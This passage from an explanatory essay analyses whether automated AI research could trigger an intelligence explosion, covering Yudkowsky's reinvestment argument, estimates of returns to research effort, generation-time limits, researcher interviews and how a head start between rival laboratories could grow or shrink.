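A system that starts well below this point can still reach it, but in practice it would need a lot of human help. If its output starts at a tenth of the staff's and their work doubles it every six months, it reaches crossover in about 20 months, even if it does none of the work itself. Working alone, it would need five years for the first doubling and nearly 12 years in total to match the staff's original output, even if each doubling took only 71% as long as the one before.

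### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how much thinking an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. He starts with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to k new ones. A chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

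The pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times faster for the same return on each neutron.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. With k below 1, good ideas run out so quickly that reinvestment soon stops producing gains. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually. With k far above 1, the first system to get sustained returns gets far ahead of everyone else. He favours the third possibility, mainly because evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. He admits that his short version of the evolutionary argument is greatly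 oversimplified. Even the full version is weak evidence about abilities beyond the human level, because evolution never produced any.

Yudkowsky observes that many discoveries have to happen in order. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Intel could have afforded to double its research staff but didn't, which suggests to him that its most valuable discoveries depended on earlier ones. This favours a fast mind over a large group. But he doubts that ever-faster hardware would drive an intelligence explosion, since chip factories take a long time to build and chips had hardly become faster at sequential work between 2004 and 2013. He expects better algorithms to matter more, perhaps with one large gain in speed when the AI removes wasted steps from its own thinking. The AI's speed might therefore jump once and then level off, in which case its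 advantage would compound through greater ability and more copies.

Yudkowsky also suggests a quick way to tell which fields are short of thinking time, which is to see whether their equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments. He infers that most research is not limited by equipment. That seems right about the supply of equipment, but cells may still be growing in the incubator overnight, so a laboratory that closes at night can still spend a large share of its research time waiting for experiments to finish.

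In the section on population, he argues that an extra decade helps science far more than extra scientists do. His evidence is that 1970–2010 doesn't seem to have brought more progress than 1930–1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. This is an impression, and he acknowledges that he knows most fields only from a distance. He considers two kinds of explanation:

- Research problems may be getting harder, or may have to be solved in order. Copies of an AI would then run into the same difficulty as people.
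- Human institutions may waste talent. Older scientists may defend their theories until they retire, for example, or an organisation may have room for only a few people whom everyone treats as important. Copies of an AI might avoid these problems.

Yudkowsky leans towards the second explanation, which would give AI copies a higher parallelisation exponent (λ) than people. He offers little direct evidence for it, and explaining why human groups scale badly isn't enough to show that groups of AIs would scale well.

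### When each doubling comes sooner

Later researchers replaced Yudkowsky's k with a quantity they could try to measure. The *returns to research effort*, r, is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. Software efficiency here means how much research thinking a fixed set of chips can do. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. The time between doublings then follows in four steps:

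1. One doubling of efficiency requires the total effort so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
4. Twice the workforce does the work in half the time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table shows the first four doublings when the first takes 30 days.

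| r | Effort compared with the previous doubling | Time compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times | 30, 60, 120, 240 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 30, 40, 54, 73 |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 1.0 times | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 30, 21, 15, 11 |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.5 |

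Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a single AI that writes one research paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. The doublings could not continue forever, because the returns to research must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the chips allow, but the software could improve enormously before then.

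Even with r below 1, a system could keep ahead of people for a long time. At r = 0.7, efficiency would double five times in about 300 days, a 32-fold gain, before progress became slow.

The calculation assumes that λ is 1. If researchers estimate r from headcounts, a lower λ leaves the threshold for r at 1, because the historical figures already include the waste in human teams. But a lower λ makes the acceleration gentler. At r = 2 and λ = 0.5, each doubling would take 84% as long as the last, instead of 71%.

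### How good are the estimates of r?

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Across many kinds of algorithm, for example, efficiency on large problems typically improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of roughly 4. Forethought advises particular caution about this estimate because most programmers and graduates don't work on improving algorithms.

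Epoch AI's more careful analyses cover several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where r plausibly lies between 0.8 and 2.4. It raises its best guess to about 1 to 4 because these figures miss some improvements made after training and most new abilities, each of which might double r. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew during the period the data cover but would stay fixed in the model. Both adjustments rest on judgement, and the final range includes both accelerating and slowing progress.

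The data have other weaknesses. The image-recognition estimate uses the number of researchers as a measure of effort, although their average quality may have changed. It also measures how much computing power it takes to train a system, whereas the model depends on how much it takes to run one. Finally, some past discoveries may have been easy only because bigger computers had just made them possible, and there would be no more of these with a fixed set of chips.

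The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect can be used to roughly update the estimate of r. Estimates of the yearly gain in AI software efficiency range from 1.5-fold for the main training phase of small models to tenfold for all stages of development together. Staff numbers at leading companies grow two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold. If staff account for a third of research spending and chips for the rest, research effort roughly triples each year, which puts r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

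But much of that effort came from computing power. A self-improving system on fixed chips gets the full benefit only if better software also lets it run proportionally more experiments. If each experiment still needs as much computing power as before, better software increases only the third of the effort that came from staff, and the effective r falls to between about 0.1 and 0.7. The dispute over experiments therefore affects both whether progress accelerates and how fast it goes.

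### The time it takes to go round the loop

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a problem with the usual equations. Economists often describe self-improvement by

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is software efficiency, k is a constant, and p determines how strongly past improvements speed up new ones. In the simple model above, p is 2 − 1/r, so it exceeds 1 exactly when r does. When p exceeds 1, the curve for A has a *vertical asymptote*, a date by which A passes every finite level.

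The equation assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but an AI first has to design a successor, train it and put it to work. The *generation time* is how long one such cycle takes. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and A stays finite however much each cycle adds. A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero quickly. This table starts with a generation time of six months.

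| How the generation time changes | Time for 10 loops | Time for 1,000 loops | Time for unlimited loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at six months | 5 years | 500 years | no limit |
| Second loop takes a half of six months, third a third, and so on | 18 months | 45 months | no limit |
| Each loop is 10% shorter than the last | 39 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| Each loop is half as long as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

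In the second row, the length of each loop shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to produce an asymptote. The second row still completes 1,000 loops more than a year sooner than the third row, which does have an asymptote. Whether a curve has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how much progress a laboratory would see in the next few years.

The last row resembles an argument the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computer chips that they themselves improve, and take two years to double the chips' speed. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years the chips' speed is infinite. But the time needed to build a chip factory can't keep halving. Forethought considers it highly unlikely that any useful loop could become arbitrarily short. The AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives a model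 its tools and instructions, but such changes would soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same.

Training runs are the most obvious obstacle today, since training a leading model can take months. Engineers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain, where a threefold share cuts a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining tenfold share makes the model more capable. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every six months, so people would need about two and a half years to find a 30-fold gain. If research went 20 times faster, finding it would take about six weeks, which is less than the length of a two-month run. Training would then limit the pace unless the AI could use many of its discoveries without retraining.

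However, a minimum generation time doesn't guarantee slow progress. Suppose every loop takes exactly one month, r is 2 and the first loop doubles efficiency. The system is then 5 times as efficient as at the start after two months, 19 times after three months and 146 times after four. This growth has no vertical asymptote, but a human organisation would hardly be able to tell it from growth that does. The example requires the fourth training run alone to deliver nearly an eightfold gain, which may be impossible.

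Forethought finds a milder course plausible. Progress first accelerates as AI takes the improvement loop from human to machine speed. Once the loop can't get any faster, each pass through it adds a similar percentage, so growth continues at a high but steady rate. Finally, progress levels off as the system approaches some limit. On this course, a fast researcher would outpace human organisations by a growing factor for a while, then by a fixed one.

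It would be hard to tell from early data which course AI was on. A system that improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third might seem to be heading for an asymptote, but it would never reach one if its growth rate kept rising by ten points a month. Forethought suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much faster the loop had become, though not how short a generation could get.

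### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Whether it happens depends on the product of three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves when research effort grows, which is the role of r;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
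- how much more capable AI becomes when its software is more efficient.

Each is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. If the product of the elasticities is above 1, progress accelerates. On this analysis, if the product were below 1, even an AI that did all the research would not start Good's intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the product passes 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents launched, and think it has been rising. An eight-point increase would double research productivity at 9% a point and triple it at 15%. They call the calculation rough. It relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, who tend to overestimate their own gains, so the true figure may be below 9%.

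A loop below the threshold can still speed up research. At 9/15, or 60%, of the required strength, a 1% gain in software would eventually lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Progress would be up to 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, but only while companies kept adding staff and chips. The multiplier of roughly 1.7 inferred from Anthropic's measured pace is below this limit.

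Passing the threshold once would not guarantee that the acceleration lasted. Suppose half the computation in a training run comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the first half, the run would still need the second. AI might produce several such spurts, most likely on problems where a computer can quickly check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could become much better at improving AI software without becoming much better at other work. It could then outpace a rival AI laboratory without outpacing a drug company.

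Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the AI further. This loop is slower because chips take time to build, but it would ease the shortage of computing power that makes a low r most likely.

### What AI researchers disagree about

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, including nine academics and 11 people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how it would happen.

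Most participants currently at the companies saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a new idea could remove. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen objections turn out to be wrong. The more sceptical participants replied that companies have investors to impress, and people at the companies acknowledged that the companies tend to attract firm believers. These are reasons for each side to distrust the other's judgement, but they don't establish which side is right.

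The more specific disagreements were about what would hold AI back. Participants raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that the best ideas are rare exceptions, whereas AI models learn what is typical. Two others thought that AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues later tested had this problem, abandoning promising ideas too early.

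Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had published on self-improvement and others through personal contacts, so the participants are not a representative sample of the profession. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before AI took over much of the routine work at the companies, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

### If the rivals have AI too

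By the time one laboratory has a fast AI researcher, its competitors will probably have something similar. A system that works ten times as fast as an unaided human laboratory has no advantage over a rival with an equally good system. AI companies may therefore be competing mainly with organisations whose AI is slightly better or worse than their own, where the outcome depends on how much a head start is worth.

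Two hypothetical companies have the same number of chips. The leader starts using AI to do all its research, and the follower does the same three months later. In both companies, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and neither learns from the other. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software is as the follower's.

| Months since the leader started | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
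|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 52 |

The follower is always exactly three months behind, but the size of the leader's advantage changes. At r = 0.5, progress slows and the advantage almost disappears. At r = 2, the leader is ahead by a factor of five after a year and a half, and the gap grows enormously over the next two months. That final growth occurs just before the model's vertical asymptote, where a real system would probably have reached some limit. If the leader's software stopped improving at that limit, the follower would catch up three months later, unless the leader had used its advantage to prevent this.

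A short head start is less useful when the self-improvement loop is longer. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both give their researchers a new system every six months, the follower has an equally good one for half of each cycle. If both do so every month, the leader is always three generations ahead.

Copying the leader's discoveries would narrow the gap. If the follower learned of each one within a month, the leader's advantage after 18 months at r = 2 would be 2.0 instead of 4.9. Extra chips could help the follower even more. With twice as many chips as the leader, it could run twice as many AI researchers. If the extra copies were fully useful, it would overtake the leader six months after the leader started, whatever the value of r. If doubling the copies added only 41% to the work, overtaking would take about ten months. A lead of a few months might therefore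 offer little protection against a rival with more computing power.

Yudkowsky nevertheless expects one project to pull far ahead of the others, as he did in his debate with Hanson. In his scenario, the systems are too different to exchange improvements, and a seven-day lead grows into a decisive one. Once software doubles every week, a seven-day lead amounts to a factor of two. He compares this with early humans, who pulled ahead because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees.

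He also describes the opposite scenario, in which similar AI systems trade improvements and a developer earns more by selling a discovery than by hiding it. Countries already catch up by importing knowledge that others have produced, which partly explains why China's economy was growing by about 8% a year when he wrote in 2013, while Australia's was growing by about 3%. Yudkowsky took this scenario more seriously because of Hanson's argument that AI systems would become more alike and because of the success of open-source chess programs, but he still thought it the less likely of the two.

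Of the 20 interview participants with a clear view, half expected companies to use research-capable AI only internally, and a fifth expected them to release it. In 12 interviews, participants said companies would keep it secret to avoid helping competitors. In 10, they expected the need for revenue to push companies towards release. A few doubted that secrets would last, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and competitors make the same discoveries independently. A university or drug company that can't rent the best systems would fall behind both AI companies, even if those two stayed level with each other.
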